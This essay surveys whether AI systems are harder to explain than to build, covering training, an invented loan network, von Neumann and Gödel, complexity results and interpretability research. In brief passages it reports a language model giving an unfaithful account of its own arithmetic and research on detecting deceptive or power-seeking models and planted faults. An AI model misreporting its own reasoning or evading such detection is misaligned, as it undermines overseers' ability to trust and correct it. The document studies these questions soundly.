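# Whether it is easier to build a complex AI system than to explain its decisions, and what that means for public safety and the courts

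## What it means to build an AI system and to explain its decisions

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help to decide who gets a loan, which patients a hospital watches most closely and what a chatbot tells its users. Most of the capable ones are built with machine learning, in which a computer works out its own procedure from examples. Older software followed instructions that a programmer had written line by line. With machine learning, engineers can produce a system that works well and still be unable to say why it gave a particular answer. The asymmetry claim is the general statement that explaining a complex AI system's decisions is harder, or costs more, than building the system.

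Many people outside engineering have a stake in whether it is easier to build a complex AI system than to explain its decisions. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist at the University of the West of England, told Scientific American in *Demystifying the Black Box That Is AI* that after a serious crash, it would be unacceptable to tell a judge that you did not understand why the car did what it did. Someone refused credit by a bank may find that answer unacceptable too. But the claim can look obvious or plainly false depending on what "build" and "explain" mean.

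### How a system gets built

The builders of a machine-learning system make three main choices: the data it will learn from, its architecture (the general layout of the calculation), and a score to improve, usually some measure of error. In a neural network, the dominant architecture, the calculation runs through layers of simple units called nodes or neurons. Each node multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple rule and passes the outcome on. The weights and a few constants are the network's parameters, whose values the builders do not choose.

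Training does that. The parameters start out at more or less arbitrary values, and the computer runs an example through the network and compares the output with the right answer. It then calculates, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would make the error larger or smaller, and shifts each one a little in the helpful direction. For a single parameter *w* the rule is

new *w* = old *w* − (step size) × (rate at which the error changes as *w* changes)

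and the computer repeats it over an enormous number of examples. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, likened a network to a box with millions of knobs. Training turns the knobs until the box does well.

Even if a complex AI system is easier to build than to explain, building one is still difficult. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. The first stage of training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Yet a developer can do all this without understanding the resulting system. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they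 learn."

### One loan, decided twice

In an invented example, a lender looks at three facts about each applicant: annual income, payments missed in the last year, and years in the current job. At first it uses a points score, a type of model that requires its user only to add, subtract and multiply a few small numbers, according to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin et al., 2021). Applicants get two points for each full £10,000 of income and one for each year in the job, and they lose three for each missed payment. They need at least eight points to get the loan.

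Someone who earns £30,000, has missed one payment and has spent three years in the job scores 6 − 3 + 3 = 6, and the lender refuses. The sum shows why, because the missed payment took off three points. The applicant would have passed with no missed payment, which would have given a score of nine, or with an income of £40,000. The applicant can check the arithmetic, dispute the missed payment, or argue that three points is too harsh a penalty.

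Now the lender switches to a small neural network, trained on its records of past loans. The network has two nodes in the middle, A and B, and one at the end. Income enters in units of £10,000, and a middle node whose total falls below zero passes on zero. Suppose training has settled on these weights:

| | Income | Missed payments | Years in job | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node A | 0.8 | −1.1 | 0.3 | −1.0 |
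| Node B | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The last node computes 1.0 × A − 1.5 × B − 0.3, and the lender approves any result above zero. The network has eleven parameters in all. For the same applicant, node A comes to 2.4 − 1.1 + 0.9 − 1.0 = 1.2, and node B to −1.5 + 0.9 + 1.2 + 0.2 = 0.8. These two values are activations, the numbers that a network computes on the way to a particular answer, and they vary between applicants while the parameters stay the same. The final result is 1.2 − 1.2 − 0.3 = −0.3, so the lender again refuses the applicant.

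Every number in the network is now on the page, but it is still hard to say why the applicant was turned down. For example, it is not obvious whether the three years in the job helped. Both middle nodes give them a positive weight, but the last node adds A and subtracts B. For this applicant, a fourth year would lower the result to −0.6. For someone on £60,000 with an otherwise identical record, node B stays at zero, and a fourth year raises the result from 3.3 to 3.6. Nobody can tell from a single parameter whether more years in the job help, and even with the full list, somebody has to work through cases to find out.

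Real lenders face the same difficulty. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) contrasts the conventional scorecard, which ties a refusal to points for each characteristic, with models built from many small decision trees. In those models, the link between heavy use of available credit and default risk can vary with payment history, the age of the credit file and other factors.

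A patient person with a pencil can work out what a network with eleven parameters does. Node B acts as a penalty that grows with missed payments and years in the job, and that a high enough income switches off. Nobody at the lender chose this policy, and it may be a poor one. In this example, training arrived at it because it reduced the error on old loans. The printout did not include this description of node B, so someone had to produce it, and networks in actual use have millions or billions of parameters.

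### Complex, and in plain sight

On 30 April 2019, a member of the ethics committee of the House of Commons of Canada asked Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, about the "black box problem". Bengio disliked the phrase. He said that anyone can look at all the numbers the system computes and that nothing is hidden: "It's not a black box. It's a complex box." People designed how such systems learn, but finding out what the systems have learned takes much more effort.

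In this sense, a system can be opaque even though its parts are open to inspection, because nobody can readily state its reasons for a decision in terms a person can follow. A company may also keep its parameters secret, but that is a separate obstacle, which disclosure would remove. Disclosure would not help the lender's own staff explain the decision, because they already had the eleven numbers. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, define opacity as a lack of knowledge about whatever in the system matters to a given person's purposes, so the same network can be more opaque to an applicant than to its developer.

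A complete and accurate record of everything a network does would be no use to anyone who wanted to know why it made a decision. Alan Fern, a computer scientist at Oregon State University who led a project in the US Defense Department's explainable-AI programme, said in Scientific American that an honest explanation would trace every firing of every node, and that the trace would be "completely uninterpretable to a human". *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes the problem using a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr. Researchers know a network completely at the level of implementation, meaning the weights and the multiplications, but they usually don't know the level above, which is the algorithm that those multiplications carry out.

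To study that level, researchers look for units more meaningful than a single parameter. Individual nodes are mostly unsuitable because one node often responds to several unrelated things. A feature is a pattern inside the network that stands for something recognisable, such as a place name or a shape. Barez and colleagues also require that strengthening or suppressing the pattern should change the behaviour connected with it. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one task. It describes a mechanism, the internal steps by which the system turns an input into an output.

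In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Inside the model, they found features representing the fact that Dallas is in Texas, connected to others representing the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. When they swapped the Texas features for California ones, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model was using the intermediate step of identifying the state.

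The vocabulary is less settled than such examples suggest. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four objects that researchers call features, from single neurons to the components of circuits. Statisticians also use the word for an input such as income. Finding a feature is only the first step in explaining a decision. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that a network can contain information that plays no part in its output, and that there is more than one way to divide its activity into features.

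### Four answers to "why?"

If the applicant asks why the network refused the loan, the lender might describe how it built the system, including which past loans it used, what error it tried to reduce, and how often the network was wrong on new cases. Bengio wanted companies to document these things so that an expert could check for discrimination, but he thought it was "probably not reasonable" to demand a detailed explanation of every decision. Such an account is useful to a regulator, but it is the same for every applicant and doesn't explain why the network refused this one.

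A more personal reply would list the inputs that mattered most. Feature attribution methods do this by scoring each input's contribution. Bengio told the committee that this was very easy once a system had been trained, but Barez and colleagues note that knowing which inputs matter does not show how the network uses them.

The lender could also tell the applicant what change would have altered the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this form of explanation in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have brought a loan offer. They argued that such a statement can help people contest a decision or do better next time, without anyone having to convey the system's internal logic. Several such statements can be true of the same decision. The invented network would have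 approved the applicant with no missed payment, with an income of £32,000, or with one year in the job instead of three. The last sounds absurd as advice, but it is as true of the network as the other two. Wachter and colleagues therefore allow for choosing among explanations, for instance by considering which facts a person can change.

Finally, an explanation can describe the mechanism that produced a decision. Kästner and Crook show what this adds using CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. When somebody stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label as the important part of the picture does not explain why CLIP classified the image by the label rather than the fruit. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text, which let them explain the error and predict how the model would behave with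 other written labels.

Whether an AI system is harder to explain than to build depends on which of these four answers counts as an explanation. Describing the training data and the error measure is very unlikely to take more work than training the system, and testing a few altered loan applications is also easy. The serious dispute is about explaining mechanisms, where Barez and colleagues measure the effort in researchers' time and experimental complexity as well as computing. Anyone who says that AI systems "cannot be explained", or that they can, ought to say which answer they have in mind.

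### Faithful explanations

An explanation of any kind can be false. Suppose the lender's refusal letter gives "insufficient time in current employment" as the reason. Most applicants would accept this without question, but a longer time in the job would have lowered this applicant's result further.

A faithful explanation reports what produced the decision. In their paper on language-processing systems, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the system's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because nothing prompts the judge to doubt it.

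A language model can give a correct answer but a wrong account of how it got there. Anthropic's researchers looked at how its model Claude adds 36 and 59, and found two paths working in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other determining the last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

Matching outputs do not make an explanation faithful either, at least in the demanding sense. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the system give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps match too. An analyst might devise a points score that agrees with the loan network on every past applicant, but it would still describe a different calculation and could disagree with the network on the next applicant. Fern's complete trace is perfectly faithful but impossible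 to follow. A good explanation has to be both faithful and short enough to understand, and much of the difficulty comes from trying to achieve both.

### Three readings of the claim

People who say that building an AI system is easier than explaining its decisions may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another.

People who say that building an AI system is easier than explaining its decisions may mean that explaining takes more money, computing and hours of work. One can measure this for each system. The result may well differ between a credit model and a chatbot, and it can change as tools improve.

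People who say that AI systems are easier to build than to explain may mean that experts currently cannot explain particular decisions, even with the most effort anyone has yet put in. This is a claim about the state of the science, so a few good explanations of single outputs would weaken it but not refute it. According to Barez and colleagues, most current methods for finding circuits examine how a model produces a single token (a word or piece of a word), and behaviour over longer stretches of text remains hard to analyse.

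The claim that explaining an AI system is harder than building one may also mean that explaining is harder in principle, so that no future tool would remove the difference. Today's failures are weak evidence for this. Barez and colleagues call the limits they describe open challenges and "not fundamental barriers". Optimists also rely on an unproved assumption, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They conjecture that when networks go beyond memorising, the algorithms they learn are ones that people can understand, and argue that the search for mechanisms cannot succeed without this principle.

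There are four views on the gap between building an AI system and explaining its decisions. The first is that explaining is harder in principle, an idea that goes back to remarks by the mathematician John von Neumann in the 1940s. The second is that the gap exists only because the tools for explaining are lacking for now. The third is that the gap is a design choice, and that lenders, courts and hospitals should use readable models, such as the points score, for decisions that matter. The fourth is that a well-tested system needs no explanation. Joel Dudley of the Icahn School of Medicine in New York, who is among those who hold this view, compared his own disease-forecasting network to the many drugs that doctors prescribe without knowing how they work.

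## The view that explaining is harder in principle

### A brain as its own simplest description

The oldest argument that explaining must be harder than building concerns the brain. On 20 September 1948, the mathematician John von Neumann compared computing machines with nervous systems in a talk in Pasadena, California. In the printed version, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, he discussed a theorem by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts about networks of idealised neurons. They had proved that some finite network can produce any behaviour that someone can describe completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words, but this left open whether anyone could write such a description.

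Von Neumann doubted that a full description of human visual recognition would be practical. Describing a triangle as three lines in a certain arrangement is easy. But people also see a triangle when the sides curve, when the lines are incomplete, or when only some shading suggests the shape, and each addition makes the description longer. Recognizing triangles is a tiny part of visual analogy, the general ability to see that one shape is like another. He thought there was no way to tell whether a full description of that ability would fill thousands of volumes, millions, or an impractical number. He suggested that the wiring of the visual brain might already be the simplest description of what it does.

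Von Neumann went further in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966). He estimated that the visual brain has about two billion switching elements. He said a simple machine is easier to describe in words than to draw in full, but he suspected that for very complicated machines "doing a thing is quicker than describing it". He tied this to Alan Turing's proof that no machine can predict the behaviour of every other machine. He concluded that in the complicated parts of formal logic, saying what an object can do is "one order of magnitude harder" than making it.

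Von Neumann made the asymmetry claim decades before anyone trained a large network. Consistent with his example, engineers later got machines to recognise objects in pictures by training networks, without anyone writing the volumes. This shows that building can come before describing, but not that describing must always lag behind. That stronger claim depends on his logical argument, in which he admitted to "twisting a logical theorem a little". He attributed the theorem to the logician Kurt Gödel.

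### Gödel's letter

Arthur Burks, who edited the lectures, could not work out which theorem this was. The recording had disappeared and the typescript was full of gaps, so he supplied some of the printed wording himself. He knew one result of Gödel's that seemed to suggest the opposite, since it showed that moving to a larger logical system can make proofs much shorter. He wrote to Gödel to ask which theorem was meant.

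Gödel replied that he had never discussed the matter with von Neumann and could only guess that von Neumann meant the theorem that a language cannot define truth for its own sentences. A complete account of a language therefore needs a richer language. Gödel concluded that describing what a mechanism does can require "new and more abstract primitive terms" than describing the mechanism itself. But he added that this "implies nothing as to the number of symbols necessary", and that the description of what the mechanism does may well be shorter.

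Research on neural networks illustrates Gödel's distinction. When Anthropic's researchers identified a feature for Texas inside a language model, they needed the word "Texas", which appears nowhere in the model's parameters. The word is more abstract than those numbers and far shorter than the pattern of activity it stands for. Finding it took a great deal of work, but it made the description simpler.

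The second half of Gödel's letter gives more support to von Neumann's conjecture. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other machine if given suitable instructions. No procedure can predict its behaviour in every case, so a complete description would have to list the cases one by one without end, even though the machine itself is finite. Gödel wrote that von Neumann's conjecture follows if one treats the universal machine as the extreme case of ordinary complicated machines. He added that this assumes a strict standard, under which a description is complete only if there is a mechanical way to get every answer from it.

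The remaining claim is a conjecture about complete descriptions of everything a machine might do, whereas the refused loan applicant asked about one decision. The lender's network is also not a universal Turing machine. It passes the numbers through its layers once and stops, so anyone can find out how it treats a given applicant by running it. If the number of possible inputs is finite, someone could in principle answer any question about the network's decisions by trying them all. Turing's result therefore doesn't make any such question unanswerable, and the only possible obstacle is how long the search takes.

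### Uphill analysis, downhill invention

The neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg made a similar claim without using formal logic. In *Vehicles*, a 1984 book of thought experiments about simple robots, he proposed that it is easier to invent a mechanism that behaves in an interesting way than to work out the mechanism from its behaviour. He called this the "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention".

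Braitenberg's Vehicle 2 has a sensor and a motor on each side, and each sensor controls the speed of one motor. Dawson (2010), in *From Bricks to Brains*, gives instructions for a Lego version with light sensors and two driven wheels. Suppose a lamp is ahead and to the right, so the right-hand sensor picks up more light. If a wire connects that sensor to the right-hand motor, the right wheel turns faster and the vehicle swings left, away from the lamp. If the wires cross, the left wheel turns faster and the vehicle heads for the lamp, speeding up as it gets closer. Braitenberg remarked that onlookers would call the vehicle with straight wires a coward and the one with crossed wires aggressive.

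Dawson attached a pen to such a robot, which drew a long, tangled line. An analyst who had only the drawing could write a program of forward moves and turns, and correct it until it reproduced the line. The program would be long and would put all the complexity inside the robot, but the robot was simple and had been following a light that somebody moved around. As Braitenberg put it, "when we analyze a mechanism, we tend to overestimate its complexity."

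The law fits neural networks only in part. Braitenberg's inventor chose the two wires and so had the explanation from the start. A developer who trains a network does not start with one, because training sets the parameters. But the developer can inspect every connection, while Braitenberg's analyst watches from outside and cannot see the wires, which would be enough to explain Vehicle 2.

Looking inside a system is not always enough to explain it, though. In *On the precarious path of reverse neuro-engineering*, Marom, Meir and colleagues (2009) built a Vehicle 2 whose two ultrasonic eyes sent signals to a dish of living cortical neurons. The robot avoided obstacles flawlessly for 1,500 seconds. Its program identified which eye had sent a signal using only the order in which eight of the neurons first fired. The researchers then imagined a physiologist, unaware of this, who suspected that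 the information lay in the total firing across all the neurons from moment to moment. They tested that idea on recordings from about 60 neurons. A statistical classifier that used only the total firing identified the correct eye about 90 per cent of the time on new data. By the usual standards the physiologist's theory would have been a good one, even though it was wrong about how the robot told the eyes apart.

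Ehud Ahissar, who reviewed the paper, suggested that a further experiment could rule out the worse theory. Marom and colleagues agreed that this might work for their robot, which they had built on a single design principle. They were less sure that evolved brains have design principles to find. The same doubt applies to trained networks, since nobody designed their internal workings either.

### Accurate or comprehensible

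Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of AI* (2019) that no explanation of a sufficiently complex system can be both fully accurate and comprehensible. A fully accurate explanation has to include everything that went into the decision, which is more than a person can follow, so any explanation short enough to follow is partly inaccurate because it leaves something out. Alan Fern's complete trace of every node illustrates this, since it is accurate but unreadable.

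This argument mistakenly treats leaving something out as a kind of inaccuracy. A statement can omit almost everything about a decision and still be entirely true. The single sentence "You would have got the loan with no missed payment" is true of the invented network without qualification. Computer scientists have precisely defined the two questions that matter here: whether short, true statements of the kind people want exist for a given decision, and how much work it takes to find them.

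### Sufficient reasons

Suppose three people vote yes or no and the majority wins. The first two vote yes, the third votes no, and the result is yes. A sufficient reason for a decision is a set of input values that fixes the decision whatever the other inputs are. The first two votes are a sufficient reason, since the result is yes however the third person votes. No single vote is sufficient, because the other two people could both have voted no. The first and third votes together are not sufficient either, because the result would then depend on the second. So the smallest sufficient reason contains two votes.

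"The first two people voted yes" is thus exact and easy to understand, and it leaves out a third of the input. But it doesn't explain how anyone counted the votes, because a sufficient reason relates the inputs to the decision and does not describe a mechanism.

With three votes, one can find the smallest sufficient reason by inspection. Suppose instead that a system has 30 yes-or-no inputs, and the question is whether some set of five is enough to fix a particular decision. There are 142,506 such sets. Each leaves 25 inputs free, which can take 2²⁵, or about 33.5 million, combinations of values that theorists call completions. Checking every completion of every set would take about 4.8 trillion runs of the system, or 55 days at a million runs a second. With 60 inputs there are about 5.5 million sets of five, which is still manageable, but each set has about 36 quadrillion completions.

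For some systems, we can find a smallest sufficient reason without checking every completion. A perceptron adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold, much like the lender's points score. Suppose four yes-or-no questions carry 5, 3, 2 and 1 points, the pass mark is 7, and an applicant answers yes to all four. We add answers to the reason one at a time, largest contribution first, and check only the worst completion, in which every other answer goes against the applicant. The first answer gives 5 points, which is not enough, but the first two give 8, so they are a smallest sufficient reason.

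The shortcut works because each input always changes the result in the same direction and by the same amount. In the lender's network, however, an extra year in the job lowered the result for one applicant and raised it for another, so there was no fixed ranking to start from.

### How hard the questions are

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues worked out how hard such questions are for different kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs. They imagined a journal that lets a machine reject papers. An author might ask for the smallest change that would have got the paper accepted, or for the smallest set of features that was enough to reject it, such as its length and font size, whatever its content. The author might also fix some inputs and ask how many ways of filling in the rest lead to acceptance. For the three voters,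 if the first votes yes, three of the four possible combinations of the other two votes give a yes.

Complexity theory sorts such problems by how the work grows with their size. A problem can be solved in polynomial time if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size. Doubling the inputs might multiply the work by four or eight, but that factor does not keep growing as the problem gets larger. These are the problems marked "quick" in the table.

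NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a yes answer. One example is whether changing at most three of a model's inputs would reverse its decision. If someone names the inputs and their new values, running the model once will show whether the decision changes. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a quick method for solving any one of them would give a quick method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

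In coNP problems, a "no" answer has evidence that is easy to check. For example, a single completion that reverses the decision shows that five values are not a sufficient reason, but showing that they are sufficient requires ruling out every such completion. Finding the smallest sufficient reason combines the two difficulties, because one has to find a small set of values and establish that all its completions lead to the same decision. This problem is in the class Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP. Even a computer that could answer any NP question instantly would still face a hard search. Finally, #P is the class of problems that involve counting solutions.

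| Question about one decision | Perceptron | Decision tree | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses it? | Quick | Quick | NP-complete |
| Is this set of values a sufficient reason? | Quick | Quick | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | Quick | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many completions give a yes? | #P-complete | Quick | #P-complete |

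The last column supports the common belief that neural networks are harder to explain than simpler models. Barceló and colleagues also found evidence that depth matters. If a standard but unproved assumption holds, and the networks' parameters do not have too many digits, finding the smallest change is strictly harder with 36 layers than with six.

The other columns show a less consistent pattern. A decision tree is a chart of yes-or-no questions that people generally find easy to read, yet finding the smallest sufficient reason for its decision is NP-complete. A person can follow the tree from top to bottom without knowing that reason. Counting completions is as hard for a perceptron as for a network, although a perceptron's count can be approximated well and quickly. The ranking of models therefore depends on the question, and Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their measure is the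 definitive notion of interpretability.

These questions all treat the network as a link between inputs and a decision. Researchers who want to explain the mechanism look for circuits inside the network instead. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) applies the same kind of analysis to that search, again for multilayer networks. It finds that many versions of the search are intractable, often even when an approximate answer is acceptable, though some more modest versions are feasible. The difficulty therefore extends beyond explanations in terms of inputs.

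### One decision or the average decision

Strict sufficient reasons must hold for every completion, however far-fetched, so they can end up including nearly all the inputs. An exact reason that lists 900 of an image's 1,000 pixels would bring back Yampolskiy's dilemma. Many researchers therefore relax the definition and ask for a set of values that fixes the decision with a probability of, say, 90 per cent. This gives up some accuracy for brevity, but the loss is quantified.

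Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, found that how hard such a reason is to find depends on whether it concerns one decision or a system's decisions in general. The example of the three voters shows why. Suppose that every combination of votes is equally likely. With no votes known, the chance of the actual result, yes, is 50 per cent. Once we know that the third person voted no, that chance falls to 25 per cent. So when explaining a single decision, adding a true fact can make the explanation worse.

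This doesn't happen when we average over all possible votes. If we fix the third person's vote and redraw the other two at random, the average chance of getting the same result rises from 50 to 62.5 per cent. Bassan and colleagues proved that, in general, fixing one more input never lowers this average chance. That makes a simple method reliable. It starts with all the inputs fixed and drops them one at a time, as long as the average stays above the target. When no single input can be dropped, no group of them can be dropped either.

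If the average is taken over a fixed dataset, this method is fast for any model that itself runs fast, including a neural network. The corresponding problem for a single decision is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, and so is finding a reason whose size is guaranteed to be within any fixed multiple of the smallest. A regulator who asks which inputs generally determine a lender's decisions can therefore get an answer with a guarantee in a reasonable time, but no method offers an applicant who asks what determined hers the same guarantee, in a reasonable time, in every case.

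### Hard in the worst case

"In every case" is an important qualification. If a problem is NP-complete, then on the usual assumption no method can solve it quickly for all possible networks. This does not establish how hard the problem is for the networks that people actually train. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their analysis and suggest looking for properties that would better predict the difficulty in practice.

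The worst cases in their proofs are networks that encode logical puzzles. A node with a weight of −1 and a constant of 1 turns a zero into a one and a one into a zero, which is the logical operation "not". Other settings give "and" and "or". So anyone can turn any logical puzzle, however hard, into a network, and a quick way to explain every network would also be a quick way to solve every such puzzle. A network trained on old loans may not contain a hard puzzle of this kind.

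Training is also hard in the worst case. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network Is NP-Complete* (1992), Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest studied a network in which two nodes feed a third. The lender's network has the same layout, but the nodes in theirs pass on only a yes or a no. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any choice of parameters makes the network reproduce a given set of examples. Developers still routinely train networks with billions of parameters, so a worst-case result about explaining neural networks does not by itself show that nobody can explain them.

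Defenders of the asymmetry claim can reply that a builder needs only some network that works, while an explainer has to explain the one that training produced. When training goes badly, the builder can add nodes, start again from different parameters, represent the data differently or accept a few more errors. Blum and Rivest described a network that is hard to train but becomes easier to train with a more powerful representation. The lender's staff, however, cannot explain the refusal by explaining a different network that is easier to understand.

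I think this reply is right about the builder's freedom but understates the explainer's. An explainer can often choose which question to answer, and can settle for a short reason instead of the shortest. Training may also produce regularities that make real networks easier to explain than the ones in the proofs. The theorems described here don't settle whether it does, so they don't prove that explaining trained networks is harder in principle than building them.

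The builder has another advantage, which has little to do with computing time. A builder can test a network on new examples and is finished if it does well enough. A good explanation has to do more than predict, since the imagined physiologist also did well on new examples and was still wrong about the robot. Experiments that change something inside the system, such as Anthropic's swap of Texas for California, are a stronger test and give the explainer something closer to the builder's test score. However, claims about mechanism that survive such tests have difficulties of their own.

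## The view that better tools will close the gap

### A microscope for networks

Many researchers who study the insides of neural networks agree that explaining AI systems lags behind building them, but they blame poor instruments and expect better ones to close the gap. Their programme owes much to *Zoom In*, an essay that Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and four colleagues at the AI company OpenAI published in March 2020. The essay compares their work to early biology, which changed once microscopes let people see cells.

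The 2020 paper "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" makes three claims it calls speculative: features are the basic units of a network, connected features form circuits, and similar features and circuits appear in different networks. It also argues that careful work can establish what a particular feature or circuit does.

Their evidence came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. One neuron in it detects cars, using input from earlier neurons that detect windows, car bodies and wheels. Its weights show that windows count as evidence of a car when they are near the top of the neuron's field of view and as evidence against one when they are near the bottom, while the reverse holds for wheels. The group also chose new weights by hand for a family of neurons that detect curves, following their own account of the mechanism, and the result behaved much like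 the original.

The third claim matters most for how much work it takes to explain a network. If the same circuits recur across networks, an explanation worked out for one can be reused for the next. Olah's group had found curve detectors in several image networks, but admitted that their evidence for recurrence was anecdotal.

### More concepts than neurons

*Zoom In* also described the programme's biggest obstacle. One neuron in InceptionV1 responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several things that seem unrelated. The usual reading of this case, given in AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons*, is that cats and cars share nothing relevant and the neuron came to respond to both by chance.

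The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over several neurons. Suppose two neurons have to represent cats, cars and trees. The network could give each concept a pair of activations: (1, 0) for a cat, (−0.5, 0.87) for a car and (−0.5, −0.87) for a tree. To check for a cat, a later part of the network multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching number in the cat's pair and adds the results. A picture of a cat then scores 1 for cat and −0.5 for each of the others, so if the network ignores negative scores, only cat remains. If a picture contains both a cat and a car, their pairs are added together, and each concept scores only 0.5. Superposition therefore works best when the concepts rarely appear together.

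In this example the first neuron is involved in all three concepts, so nobody could understand it in isolation. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* warns against equating superposition with polysemanticity. Researchers observe polysemantic neurons, and superposition is only one of several possible causes.

If superposition is the cause, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can study anything else. The main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Anthropic's researchers found their Texas feature with a related method.

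### A target for 2027

By April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, was close to a breakthrough. In his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* he hoped for something like a brain scan for AI, which would reveal a model's particular weaknesses and any tendency to deceive or seek power. He set Anthropic the goal of getting interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He bet strongly on a full scan within five to ten years, but feared that very powerful AI would arrive first.

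Amodei cited Anthropic's discovery of more than 30 million features in one mid-sized model, though he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts. He also cited a test in which one team planted a fault in a model and several others tried to find it. Most succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. He also mentioned mortgages, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions and some AI systems are not used because they are opaque.

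The target is narrower than explaining a model's individual decisions. A scan could detect that a model tends to deceive without explaining why it turned down a particular borrower. Some researchers doubt that even this narrower goal is achievable. Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* in May 2025 that neither looking inside models nor testing them from outside was likely to be highly reliable. He wanted developers to combine several imperfect safeguards. With 2027 about to begin, the reactions to Cammarata's latest essay show that experts still disagree about how much of a leading model anyone understands.

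### Google DeepMind lowers its aims

In 2025, Nanda's own team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which he published that December with Lewis Smith and six other colleagues, describes the team's plan to choose problems that suited its skills and judge its progress by experiment.

Disappointment with the existing tools was part of the reason. In March 2025 the team had reported testing whether sparse autoencoders helped detect users' harmful requests from a model's internal activity. A probe, a simple classifier trained directly on that activity, did almost perfectly, even on kinds of requests missing from its training data. Classifiers built on the autoencoder's features did worse on the unfamiliar requests. The features looked meaningful to people but gave no advantage on this task.

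The result exposed a problem in measuring progress. Researchers trying to understand a whole network can work for years without knowing whether they are getting closer, because nobody has the correct explanation to compare with theirs. Progress is easier to measure on a narrower task, such as catching harmful requests, because researchers can count how many they miss. But a probe can detect a harmful request without anyone learning how the model handles it.

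The March result is evidence against a particular tool, but it does not show whether the networks themselves are hard to read. Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, has since argued that the tool was unnecessary.

### "Already clean"

Cammarata now works at Goodfire, a start-up that develops interpretability tools. On 15 October 2026 he challenged the field's standard view in an essay of nearly 26,000 words. *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the essay's admirers included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

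Cammarata's working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is that researchers misread the evidence for superposition, including evidence he helped collect. He thinks a network's own neurons are readable, so researchers do not need to train a second network to untangle them.

The cat-and-car neuron is his best-known case. He told MIT Technology Review that it was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of the magazine's report. On this reading, the neuron detects a single feature, and "cat" and "car" were poor names for it. If so, it should also respond to V shapes that belong to neither animals nor vehicles, which we would not expect from a neuron that detects two unrelated things.

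Cammarata also reconsidered a circuit from *Zoom In* in which the network seemed to spread its car feature over a group of dog neurons. In 2020 he and Olah thought this stored the feature so that later neurons could retrieve it. He now reports that no later neuron uses that combination of dog neurons, and he knows of no other published circuit that fits the original interpretation.

His new experiments started with InceptionV1. He could interpret almost no neurons in the original network's last layer, which he blames on design faults that overloaded the later layers and on weak tools for viewing them. He retrained the network with ordinary modern improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He found that neurons in the smallest versions covered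 broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. If networks mix unrelated concepts when they run short of neurons, those versions should have shown the most mixing, but they did not.

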